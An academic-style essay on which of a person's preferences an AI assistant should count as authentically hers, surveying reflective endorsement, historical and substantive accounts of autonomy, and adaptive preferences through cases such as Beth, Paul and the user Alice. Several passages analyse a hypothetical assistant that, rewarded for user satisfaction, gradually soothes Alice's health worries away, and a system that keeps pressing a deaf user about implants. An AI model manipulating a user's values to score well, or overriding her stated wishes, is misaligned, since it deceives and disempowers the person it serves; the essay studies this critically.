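In one study, 21 participants from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid world behaved respectfully towards the other agents. The participants disagreed a good deal. Together they used 12 different features, and only two participants relied on exactly the same set. Blair and colleagues compared their system with a similar one that collected feedback without the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for one answer being more common than the other, was 68 per cent with the dialogue and 59 per cent without it. In another study, nine participants judged dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and the figures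 were 65 and 53 per cent.

So the dialogue helped, though the second study was very small and its estimated gain of 12 points had a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 27. The dialogue was also not always the best method. When Blair and colleagues trained a simple neural network for each participant on 30 labelled examples, it reached only 59 per cent on the apple task but 79 per cent on the car dilemmas. The reflective system had used four examples per person on the apples and six on the cars. The reflective system has the advantage when people differ and data are scarce.

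It is less clear whether the system found out what participants already valued. Several changed their definition of respect after reading its suggestions. They also labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so the accuracy figures measure how well the system predicted their views at that point. Some of the gain may have come from participants expressing themselves better and some from their moving towards ideas the system had suggested, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

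Blair and colleagues regard the changes as a benefit of reflection, and they may be right. Brown describes a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. It would be odd to call her wish inauthentic because a question prompted it. But the colleague asks once and has nothing to gain, whereas a company's assistant could put leading questions to millions of people. Even if participants approved of their new definitions, that would not settle whether the changes were a benefit of reflection, since people in choice-blindness experiments defend choices they never made.

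In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman ask people whether they endorse changes in values. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond to a hard question, such as a request for advice about abortion, and writes a short "values card" describing what the participant thinks is worth paying attention to. Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether the person became wiser. Their answers form a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to those that people judged wiser in a given context.

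A trial of this method used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and about the same share thought the final graph fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. These figures are encouraging for a way of handling disagreement, but they do not show that the values were authentic, because people can feel well represented by a summary of views that somebody else talked them into. The graph also pools judgements. It can show that many people think a change is a gain in wisdom, but if Alice disagrees, using the graph to decide what she wants would replace her endorsement with theirs.

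### What someone would endorse after more thought

These methods rely on what people think now, or after a short conversation. Since people have examined so few of their preferences, another approach is to ask what they would endorse after thinking for much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed this for humanity as a whole. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where the answers agree. Considering who people wish to be builds their second-order desires into the extrapolation.

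For a single person, this resembles an ideal adviser theory in philosophy. Roughly, what is good for Alice is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for the actual Alice. This approach could help with the tainted endorser, since the woman who is ashamed of her ambition might recognize, after enough reflection, that the shame came from her upbringing.

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that there is a single such adviser. To compare the lives open to Alice, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. If she samples them one after another, each changes how the next one strikes her. She cannot fairly sample some lives while remembering others, because part of what those lives are like is not knowing about the alternatives. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds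 that appreciating a life takes particular character traits, and the traits that reveal what is good in one life may hide what is good in another. An adviser who had experienced all these lives might be so different from Alice that it is unclear why Alice should care what she recommends.

The preferences a person endorses on reflection may depend on the order of the experiences they reflect on. For example, a system might run two simulations of a young man deciding whether to enter a monastery. In one, he spends a year with the monks and then a year with his sister's children. In the other, he does the same in reverse. By the end, one simulated man wants to take vows and the other wants a family, and each approves of his conclusion and of how he reached it. A system that ran only one simulation would report the result as what the man really wants, even though the system's choice of order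 had determined that result.

Yudkowsky anticipated that extrapolations might scatter in this way, and called it spread. He proposes acting only where they converge. That is sensible caution, but it leaves the young man without guidance on the question he needed help with. Another remedy is to let him choose how to reflect, but he would then be choosing with his present, unexamined preferences, which brings back the regress. Armstrong raises a related problem with relying on very long reflection, during which a person's values may drift and settle somewhere more or less by chance.

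These objections are weak against short reflection that a person does herself. If Alice sleeps on a decision, she can object to how the question was asked, and she is still recognisably the person who has to live with the answer. The case for overruling her in favour of a simulated Alice who has thought for a century is far weaker.

### What Alice approves of

In history (a), Alice approves of her request after thinking it over, so the assistant orders the meal. Her earlier instruction to refuse such requests was a clear second-order volition, but she has withdrawn it after reflection. Whether an earlier self can bind a later one is a separate dispute.

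In history (b), the assistant soothed her worries away, and the verdict depends on how thoroughly it did so. If she craves the food but wishes she still cared about her diet, the assistant should not treat the craving as decisive. This improves on correcting her beliefs, which would have left the craving in place as an informed preference. Bratman's account might also count against the craving if she still has a long-term plan to eat well but has stopped thinking about it. But the later Alice whom Carroll and colleagues describe has no such wish, and her desires, values and plans may all agree, just as they do in (a). Under a purely structural account, the assistant must then order the meal, even if she reads a full record of the soothing and does not mind.

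Extrapolation may not help Alice either. If the assistant extrapolates from her views after it has soothed her, it starts from attitudes it produced. After enough thought, she might recover her old concern, or she might become more sure that she is better off without it.

In history (c), where she has had no affordable alternative for years, she can approve of ordering the meal tonight without approving of how her tastes have changed. If asked, she may say she wishes she still wanted other food. That wish would count in favour of opening a grocer nearby, even though her current appetite would not. Or she may say that she is used to her diet and doesn't want to change. On the weaker test that suited Tom and his television, that answer is enough to make the preference her own.

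## Satisfying only preferences formed in the right way

A structural account cannot distinguish history (a), where Alice thought over her diet, from history (b), where the assistant soothed her worries away, if she ends up with the same attitudes in both. Historical accounts can, because their criteria also include how she came to want the meal.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument for considering how a preference was formed comes from an example in Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she has concluded that other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, and when persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers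 to replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and on reflection approves of her new life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

Any test that looks only at present attitudes will give the two women the same result. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Frankfurt, who defends such a test, apparently accepts this. Other defenders, such as David Shoemaker, argue that the brainwashed person must lack the ability to question her new values. Weimer answers that the brainwashers need not remove that ability. They can make the new values so central that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom judges the values themselves. Most people probably treat their deepest values this way, so this habit does not distinguish Beth from Ann.

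Mele thinks the problem is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values through informed reflection. The dean's arguments had engaged those capacities, which is why she could turn him down. On Mele's full theory, as Weimer presents it, bypassing disqualifies a value if it also leaves the person practically unable to get rid of it. This means she cannot bring about the conditions in which she could give it up, and they will not arise on their own. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that the person arranged herself. If a smoker pays a hypnotist to give her a distaste for cigarettes, the distaste can therefore count as her own, even though the hypnotist bypassed her reasoning. Mele also makes an exception for someone who already had values that would support the new one.

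### Christman's conditions

John Christman gives the deciding role to the person's own reaction to the process. His *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) sets three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes before criticising them. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to how it was developing, or she would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
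2. Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman requires only minimal rationality. A person's beliefs must not manifestly contradict one another, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. He rejects a requirement that she have objectively good reasons for her desires, because it would separate her autonomy from the judgements she actually makes. He also does not rule out any way of forming desires, because he argues that, however strange it is, one can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her desires that way.

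This test has a different result for Paul, whom the retreat centre's staff trained to want to give them his income. If he had noticed in the first month that they were warm only when he donated, he would probably have taken offence and kept his money. So his desire fails the first condition, even though he has since learned what they did and accepted it.

The test can also count too many desires as a person's own. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who deliberately addicts herself to heroin for research. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous but finds that she cannot stop. Because she approved of every stage of the craving's development, it still counts as her own under the 1991 conditions, even though she can no longer resist it. Mele concludes that a test must consider whether the person can now control a desire, as well as how it developed.

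Weimer adds the case of an addict who has enough willpower to quit but whose addiction prevents her from ever reconsidering her desire. He would require that a person remain disposed to review a desire rationally when important new evidence turns up, and able to give it up if she concludes she should. Her values can still be hard to abandon. Martin Luther's refusal to recant can be his own even if he could not have done otherwise, provided he could have responded to proof that a translator had forged the passages he relied on.

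By 2009, in *The Politics of Persons*, Christman had changed the test. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the new conditions, which apply to a person's basic values and commitments:

- She is competent to form effective intentions to act on the value.
- She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
- If she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it, she would not be alienated from it.
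- Nothing that distorts reflection constrains the reflection in question.

Alienation is stronger than a lack of enthusiasm. A person is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life. Tom thinks little of his taste for terrible television but would keep it, so he is not alienated from it. Christman also does not require that people be able to revise their commitments. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers such a requirement unrealistic because some people's commitments define them completely.

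Christman's 2009 test handles one of his own worries about the 1991 test well. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) conceded that someone might love playing the piano but hate the techniques her teacher used on her. If she would have resisted those techniques as a child, the 1991 test may imply that her love of the piano is not her own. Under the 2009 test, it is her own if she is still glad to play when she considers how she was taught.

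But the new test probably no longer supports the verdicts on Paul and Beth. Paul knows what the staff did and still wants to donate. If someone told Beth about the dean's scheme, she would judge it by the values the brainwashers gave her, and might be grateful. Weimer argues more generally that a person's response to such a hypothetical test depends on her present psychology, so the test has trouble distinguishing any two people whose psychologies match. In 1991, Christman had objected to a similar proposal by Robert Young, arguing that severe enough conditioning could make someone identify with a desire even after she learned its source. His own later test avoids this objection only if such conditioning counts as distorting reflection. Most of the disagreement about Beth then concerns the last condition, and applying it to her requires a separate account of which influences distort reflection.

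### Ammann's three jazz lovers

Nora Ammann applies the historical approach to AI in a 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, and a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns procedure, so a government with good policies may still have seized power illegitimately. She judges a value change by the process that produced it because the change also alters the standards the person would use to judge the result, and it is unclear whether the old or the new standards should apply.

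Three people in her posts come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to appreciate the music. (The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration.)
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
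- Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed, and are reading books on jazz and going to concerts.

Ammann judges the process by how far the person determined it and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to begin and could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then undermined her control. Ammann counts Finley's case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley did not set out to learn about jazz, the system served a company's revenue more than Finley's curiosity, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But the system did nothing like what the cult did to Elsa.

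That seems the right verdict on Finley, and a criterion that comes in degrees has an advantage over pass or fail. Still, its two parts can conflict. Someone who checks herself into a clinic that will not release her for a month gives up the power to change course so that she can determine the outcome. In other cases a person has this power, but it is of little use. Finley could have closed the app at any moment, but would have had a reason to only if they had noticed how it was changing their tastes.

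Ammann says that self-determination is not all there is to legitimacy, and she wants to test the idea against parenting and education. She also accepts that some changes for the better would fail her criterion. For example, pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful overnight would fail it, unless the process somehow respected each person's control over the change. She thinks that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

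The other half of her claim, about preventing legitimate change, guards against a misuse of the historical account. A system that looks for bad influences might favor a person's oldest preferences because fewer people have had a chance to tamper with them. An assistant that served only Daniel's original tastes would never have suggested a second concert. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change.

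*Moral Change or Noise* (2025) applies the distinction to systems that learn from people's moral judgements. When someone's judgements change because her preferences have become better formed, the system should account for the change, perhaps by weighting her earlier and later answers differently. If her answers merely fluctuate, methods that tolerate noise are more suitable. The answers alone may not show which is happening, so the designers also need to understand why her answers changed.

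### Causes nobody chose

Even Daniel's efforts had causes he did not choose. A friend who loved jazz took him to the concert, and his upbringing presumably contributed to his patience. If a preference fails whenever its causes lie outside a person's control, every preference fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers called incompatibilists accept something close to this. They hold that people do not govern themselves if events beyond their control determine their motives, and that mind control is just a vivid example. Even if this view is true, it cannot help a system choose among Alice's preferences, since all of them would fail.

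Christman opens his 1991 paper by granting that no person is self-made. A historical account need not require self-creation, and Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, explains how it can avoid doing so. He distinguishes a positive historical requirement, that a person have a certain kind of past, from a negative one, which requires only that she not have a certain kind of past, such as one in which the dean had her brainwashed overnight. Mele is writing about responsibility for actions, but the distinction also applies to owning a preference.

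Mele prefers the negative kind of requirement because a being with no past might still own its desires. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them. She seems able to own her desires from the first moment, although she has done nothing to acquire them. If she can, she is a counterexample to every positive requirement, but not to a negative one, because nobody bypassed her capacities for control. On some theories of thought, a being without a past could not have thoughts at all. Mele does not claim that Athena is possible, but he would rather not rely on her being impossible.

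Childhood is a harder case because children, unlike Athena, get their first values from other people before they can assess them. Michael McKenna suggests that for a child just becoming responsible, the source of her values does not matter. Her values are a matter of luck either way, and they are disqualified only if their content is so objectionable that it impairs her moral agency. Mele disagrees. Suppose manipulators replace a kind little boy's values with a rascal's overnight, and he is cruel to a playmate the next morning. It seems unfair to blame him. Even if he was not yet responsible for his old values, he had some control over them because he had learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted, and the manipulators erased the results of that learning.

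This suggests a reasonable way to separate upbringing from brainwashing. Parents give a child values before she can evaluate them, but ordinary upbringing also develops the abilities she will later use to question those values. Beth's brainwashers replaced values she had already formed using those abilities. The distinction is less clear for the woman whose family taught her that ambition is ugly. Her relatives may have relied on disapproving looks rather than arguments, but parents also teach their children not to litter this way.

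Frankfurt rejects this approach. He holds, in passages Mele quotes, that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it is well integrated with the rest of his psychology, how he came to have it makes no difference to his responsibility. Beth's situation after the brainwashing gives this view some support. She would refuse an offer to restore her old values, and if her friends restored them anyway, they would be bypassing her capacities a second time. This is a strong reason not to change her back by force, but a weaker reason to think that she and Ann stand in the same relation to their work, because Beth could have a right to keep her new values even though it was wrong to give them to her.

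### Who does the imagining

Most people never examine how their desires form, so Christman's tests usually depend on what they would have felt if they had. In his reply to Mele, Christman calls such conditions "notoriously problematic" because irrelevant accidents could change the answer. If Alice had noticed the assistant soothing her, she might have resisted on the day her uncle had a heart attack but not on the last evening of a good holiday. The 2009 version reduces this problem by imagining reflection in a variety of conditions, but someone still has to choose the conditions.

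Quante points out that an onlooker may carry out the reflection hypothetically and attribute it to the person. If the onlooker is an AI system, it predicts how Alice would react to her own history and then treats the prediction as her verdict. Quante also finds the standard unclear. If any degree of alienation disqualifies a value, the test is about as demanding as the requirement of wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to avoid, but if only deep alienation disqualifies it, almost every value passes.

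Quante instead proposes treating people as autonomous by default and looking further only when there is a particular reason for doubt. For value learning, this seems better than running a hypothetical test on every request. An AI system would give Alice tea when she asks for it, but would look again at her request for fast food if a record showed that her assistant had spent months calming her worries about her health. The default does not settle who should do the imagining that the test requires, but it makes the test necessary much less often.

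### When an origin discredits a value

The historical account still needs to explain why some causes count against a preference and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts incomplete if they simply stipulate that certain influences interfere with self-government. One possible explanation comes from the study of belief. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example about a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have produced it either way.

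Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track the truth about what is valuable.
3. So the values it shaped are unjustified.

Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and ask what follows for AI if they have any force. But the reasoning also applies to causes more recent than evolution. Suppose the assistant has left Alice believing that fast food is harmless for someone in her condition. Its training rewarded reassurance because reassurance made her satisfied, so it would have reassured her whatever the truth was, and her belief has the same problem as the belief about baobabs.

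It is harder to see how the argument could discredit her taste for burgers, because liking a burger is not a claim that could be true or false. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk table manners by tracing their history, because our attitudes determine what good manners are, so different attitudes would have made different manners correct.

Beth's new values fall between a belief and a taste. She judges that philosophy deserves twelve hours a day, and the brainwashers would have given her that judgement whether or not it was correct. If there is a fact about how she ought to live that does not depend on her attitudes, the brainwashing undercuts her judgement. But if what is good for her depends on what she values, her new values may have made the judgement correct, just as different attitudes would have made different manners correct.

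Debunking arguments also risk undermining too many values. Perhaps Ann loves philosophy because her father was proud of her first essay. His pride may have been no better a guide to the value of philosophy than the dean's wish for productivity. Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target every value in some domain. They consider global arguments arguably the least plausible, because rejecting one may be more reasonable than overhauling a large part of what one believes. A local argument against Beth's devotion would have to identify a flaw in brainwashing that a father's pride does not share.

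Insensitivity to the truth is probably not enough to do that. A better candidate is Mele's point that Beth had considered how she wanted to live and the dean replaced her answer with his own. That objection applies to tastes as well as judgements, because it concerns who controlled the change, not whether the result is correct. The objection also leaves open whether the result is worth keeping. Elsa may leave the cult, listen to the records again by herself and find that she was right about jazz. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Christman's 1991 model has difficulty with cases where someone endorses a desire but rejects the means that produced it. The difficulty is smaller on Ammann's criterion, because Elsa's fresh listening is a new process that she controls.

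### How Alice came to ask

In history (a), Alice reconsidered her diet herself and could have reached a different conclusion. Under every version of the account, the assistant may order the meal.

In history (b), the versions disagree. If Alice had noticed in the first weeks that the assistant was calming her because calm users were scored as satisfied, she would almost certainly have objected, since Carroll and colleagues describe the earlier Alice as horrified by the outcome. Her request therefore fails Christman's 1991 test. The later Alice can read the whole record and not mind, so the request passes his 2009 test unless the soothing counts as distorting her reflection. Mele's conditions for disqualifying a value probably do not apply, since a frank conversation with a doctor might revive her old concern. But he intended those conditions for extreme cases like Beth's and does not say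 that everything milder is acceptable. Alice's case is worse than Finley's on Ammann's criterion, because she had told the assistant to help her eat well, while Finley had no view about jazz. She also could not correct a process she did not know about. The 1991 test and Ammann's criterion seem closest to the truth here, so the assistant should give this request less authority than in (a).

History (c), in which Alice has had no affordable alternative for years, fits the account poorly because nobody bypassed her reasoning. If she had noticed her tastes narrowing, she might have resented the prices without resisting the taste, much as the pianist resents her teacher but not the piano. Ammann's criterion counts against the preference, since Alice could not have changed course without more money. But it would also count against the tastes of someone who grew up happily in a fishing village eating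 herring every night. If Alice's preference is suspect and the villager's is not, the difference seems to be how bad Alice's options were.

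## Judging preferences by their content, their circumstances or a social role

A villager who grew up on herring and Alice, who has had no affordable alternative to fast food, both came to like what was available. Alice's taste looks more suspect, although nobody manipulated either of them and both may be content. Some philosophers explain the difference by how people adjust to lacking other options, and others by what a person wants or the conditions she lives in. On all these views, a preference can be suspect even if the person approves of it and nobody manipulated her.

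### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too sour to eat. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarianism. If a society chooses the options that best satisfy people's wants, it will record no loss when the fox goes without grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he expected to go without. Elster calls a preference that forms this way adaptive.

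La Fontaine's fox has a false belief about the grapes, which someone could correct by handing him one. A fox who had lost interest in grapes would have made no mistake, so his informed preference would be the same as his actual one. No one needs to have manipulated either fox. Elster thinks this kind of change happens "behind the back" of the person, who escapes the discomfort of wanting something out of reach without noticing it.

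People also adapt on purpose. For example, a runner who ruins his knee might set out to love swimming instead. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't think it threatens autonomy the way the fox's adaptation does. But both the runner and the fox end up wanting what they can have, so Elster needs to explain the difference. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds that Elster's explanations are inconsistent with one another.

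One explanation is that the fox adapts unconsciously, but most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire to sleep at the end of the day. Another is that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas second-order preferences shape the swimmer's. A drive can shape preferences consciously. Colburn describes someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. A second-order preference can also work unconsciously. For example, a wife who wants to have only obedient desires may suppress her wish not to wash the dishes without realizing it.

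Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. On a natural reading, the influence works only while it stays hidden. The swimmer can say that he took up swimming because of his knee and carry on swimming, but the fox could hardly admit that he dislikes grapes because he can't reach them and go on disliking them for that reason.

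This is the best of the proposed distinctions, but it may not exclude Alice's preference for burgers. She might say, accurately, that she got used to them because they were all she could afford and that she now likes them. If so, the influence isn't covert, and anyone who still objects to relying on her preference needs a reason that doesn't depend on what she knows about herself.

### What people need to live decently

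Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in India whose husband beat her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Unlike the fox, she did not persuade herself that she was missing nothing. Nussbaum attributes attitudes like hers to lifelong habituation, so Vasanti may never have wanted something better and then given it up.

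Nussbaum's remedy is a list of ten central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be certain things. They include bodily health, safety from violence, education, friendship and some control over one's surroundings. She argues that governments should secure a minimum of each for everyone, so Vasanti's resignation is no reason to leave her unprotected. People may decline to use these opportunities, as when someone with plenty of food fasts. This makes the list more useful to a government deciding what to provide than to an assistant deciding whether to order one meal.

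Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, separates this criticism from Elster's claim that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. He also notes that few critics would disregard such preferences altogether.

Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) uses both content and circumstances to judge preferences. Roughly, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and the person would probably change it after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. Basic flourishing is a deliberately low standard that Khader hopes people from different cultures could agree on.

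This definition explains the difference between Alice and the villager better than Colburn's test does. A diet of herring is compatible with a decent life, and the villager had decent alternatives to most things. Alice's diet threatens her health, and she developed her taste for it when she could afford nothing else. But to apply the last part of the definition, a system would have to guess what Alice would want with a good grocer nearby, because nobody can be sure until there is one.

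### Building the standard into autonomy

Khader allows that a person with an adaptive preference may be fully autonomous. Substantive accounts instead make some of these standards part of autonomy.

Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. Christman's 1991 test would probably count her desire for that look as her own, because she absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had been paying attention. Natalie Stoljar has defended what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. Not everyone shares this intuition, and those who do disagree about what it implies.

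Strong substantive accounts restrict what an autonomous person can want. Their standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to another city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She has no mixed feelings about this, so her deference would seem to be autonomous on Frankfurt's account. On a strong substantive account, her preference for subservience is not autonomous, however she came to have it.

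Benson's account is weaker in that it rules out no preference by its content. He requires a person to regard herself as competent to answer for what she does. He imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. Because she trusts him and the medical establishment behind him, she comes to doubt her own judgement. She can still reason, but on Benson's view she has lost some of her autonomy. His account is persuasive in her case but fits the student less well, because the student may defend her beauty routine with complete confidence.

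Marina Oshana looks mainly at a person's circumstances, and holds that an autonomous person must have actual power over the important parts of her life. A woman under Taliban rule who is not allowed to travel without a male relative and has no legal custody of her children lacks that power, even if she approves of the arrangement. Conversely, a rational prisoner who has just been released is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison. Stoljar's later work also appeals to circumstances, requiring that a person be able to go against oppressive norms without ending up worse off.

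Oshana's account is a poor rule for choosing among a person's preferences, even if it is plausible as an account of this woman's life. It applies to her whole situation, so it doesn't distinguish her wish for tea from her wish to obey her brother. A system that discounted everything she wanted would leave her with even less power.

### Whose testimony gets discounted

Critics of strong substantive accounts complain that they confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. Suppose a woman enters a convent after years of thought and takes a vow of obedience. Someone who denies that the Deferential Wife is autonomous must either say the same about the nun or explain why obeying an abbess is different. The explanation would probably depend on a contested view about religion and marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general article on autonomy raises a similar worry, that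 the concept will end up covering only lives acceptable from a particular political standpoint.

The objection matters in practice because autonomy usually protects people from others who would overrule them for their own good. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that if decent social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous than the people who dominate them. They would therefore have less right to run their own lives. Coercing them might even seem to give them autonomy if it improved their opportunities. She points out that Oshana explicitly accepts strong paternalistic intervention in some cases.

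Outsiders are also liable to misread what people want. Uma Narayan describes women in an Indian Sufi community who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and movement but value the standing it gives them. Khader adds that the women depend partly on income from a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity. Someone who attributed their veiling to resignation would overlook the women's fairly shrewd judgement about their options.

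Khader gives the example of Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair and tries to seem agreeable because clients and colleagues then treat her as more competent. Refusing would hurt her career, and complying may help keep the expectation in place. Her preference for the beauty routine is therefore good evidence of what will help her under the present norms but poor evidence that those norms are fair. A system can go wrong by taking the preference as evidence that the norms are fair, or by dismissing it as evidence of what will help her.

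Elizabeth Barnes makes a related argument about disability, most fully in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not want to be rid of their disabilities. Other people often dismiss this testimony as adaptation, but in doing so they assume that disability makes life worse, which is what the testimony was supposed to be evidence about. The same reasoning would let a hostile majority dismiss gay people's satisfaction with their lives. Some disabled people may still have adapted to bad treatment, but their disability alone cannot show that they have.

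This is a serious concern for value learning. A deaf user might tell her assistant to stop suggesting cochlear implants. If its designers had classed contentment with deafness as an adaptive preference, the assistant would keep raising the subject and treat her objections as further evidence that the classification was right.

### Replies to the objection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fabian Freyenhagen replies that a weakly substantive account need not impose one group's way of life if reasonable people with different outlooks could accept its values. That seems plausible for Benson's requirement, since most people can agree that someone should see herself as entitled to speak for herself. But many of the preferences that led philosophers to propose substantive accounts would meet such a modest standard.

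Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into having opportunities, having the skills to run one's life, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. On her view, someone who lacks only opportunities has a claim to better ones, and nobody has grounds to override her decisions. Khader replies that the distinction alone doesn't establish this, because if opportunities and self-government are both parts of autonomy, Mackenzie must also explain why losing self-government matters more than gaining opportunities. Khader seems right that it is simpler not to count opportunities as part of autonomy. One can then say that the woman under Taliban rule suffers a grave injustice without casting doubt on anything she says she wants.

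Andrea Westlund proposes a test of autonomy that does not depend on the content of a preference. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. On her account, only the woman who is prepared to consider and respond to challenges to her commitment is autonomous, even if the challenges don't convince her. An assistant could look for this readiness without deciding whether subordination is acceptable. It should be careful about concluding that someone lacks the readiness, because a person who declines to justify her choice of dinner to a chatbot may just not want to discuss dinner.

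Khader advises deliberating with people instead of overruling them. An oppressed person's apparent mistake is often a correct judgement about disadvantages that outsiders cannot easily see. On this approach, suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a reason to ask questions and mention alternatives. Diana Meyers describes education programmes on female genital cutting that work in a similar way. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. The programmes had an aim and so were not neutral, but they left the women better able to decide for themselves.

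### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences change too much, and depend too much on context, to be the target for an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life. They think such an assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and that systems with narrower tasks should follow the norms of those tasks. They want the people affected to negotiate and agree on these norms. Different systems would then follow different norms, and nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into a single ranking.

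Existing jobs give some idea of how a social role could guide these judgments. A careful solicitor drafting an elderly woman's will asks to see her without her son in the room, to check that she isn't under pressure. A barman checks for competence, and stops serving a customer who can barely stand. A librarian lends a book without checking for either or asking why the reader wants it, because the reader's reasons are none of her business.

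This seems better than applying one test everywhere. The test can vary with the stakes, and people can challenge a published rule more easily than a private verdict about their authenticity. But the solicitor's role, at least, still includes a test of authenticity, since she sees her client alone in case the client's stated wishes are not the client's own. Anyone writing a similar norm for AI assistants would have to decide which pressures matter, and would need the theories of autonomy, or something like them, to do it.

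Requiring agreement raises the problem of adaptive preferences again. Users who have put up with intrusive notifications for years and no longer mind them may agree to a norm that lets an assistant interrupt constantly. If the negotiators take this view at face value, an adaptive preference shapes the norm, but to discount it they need a test for adaptive preferences before the negotiation starts. Khader's arguments suggest that the people most likely to have adapted should take part anyway, since they know most about what they would lose under a norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their proposal as part of a research agenda and do not claim to have a decisive argument for it.

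### Thick models of value

The later paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how systems represent what people care about. It objects that a preference ordering, like the utility function in the Boltzmann model, contains no information about where a preference came from or the person's reasons for it.

Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences by adjusting for biases or excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction relies on a judgement from outside the preferences, because someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice. These corrections can also only remove distorted preferences, not identify what the person values instead.

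They therefore propose thick models of value, named after thick concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. A thick model would represent why someone cares about a thing and how it fits with their other values. It would limit what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without settling which values anyone should hold. In one of their examples, an assistant helping a user with her health establishes that by health she means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. If Alice means the same, a burger on Friday may not threaten what she was trying to protect.

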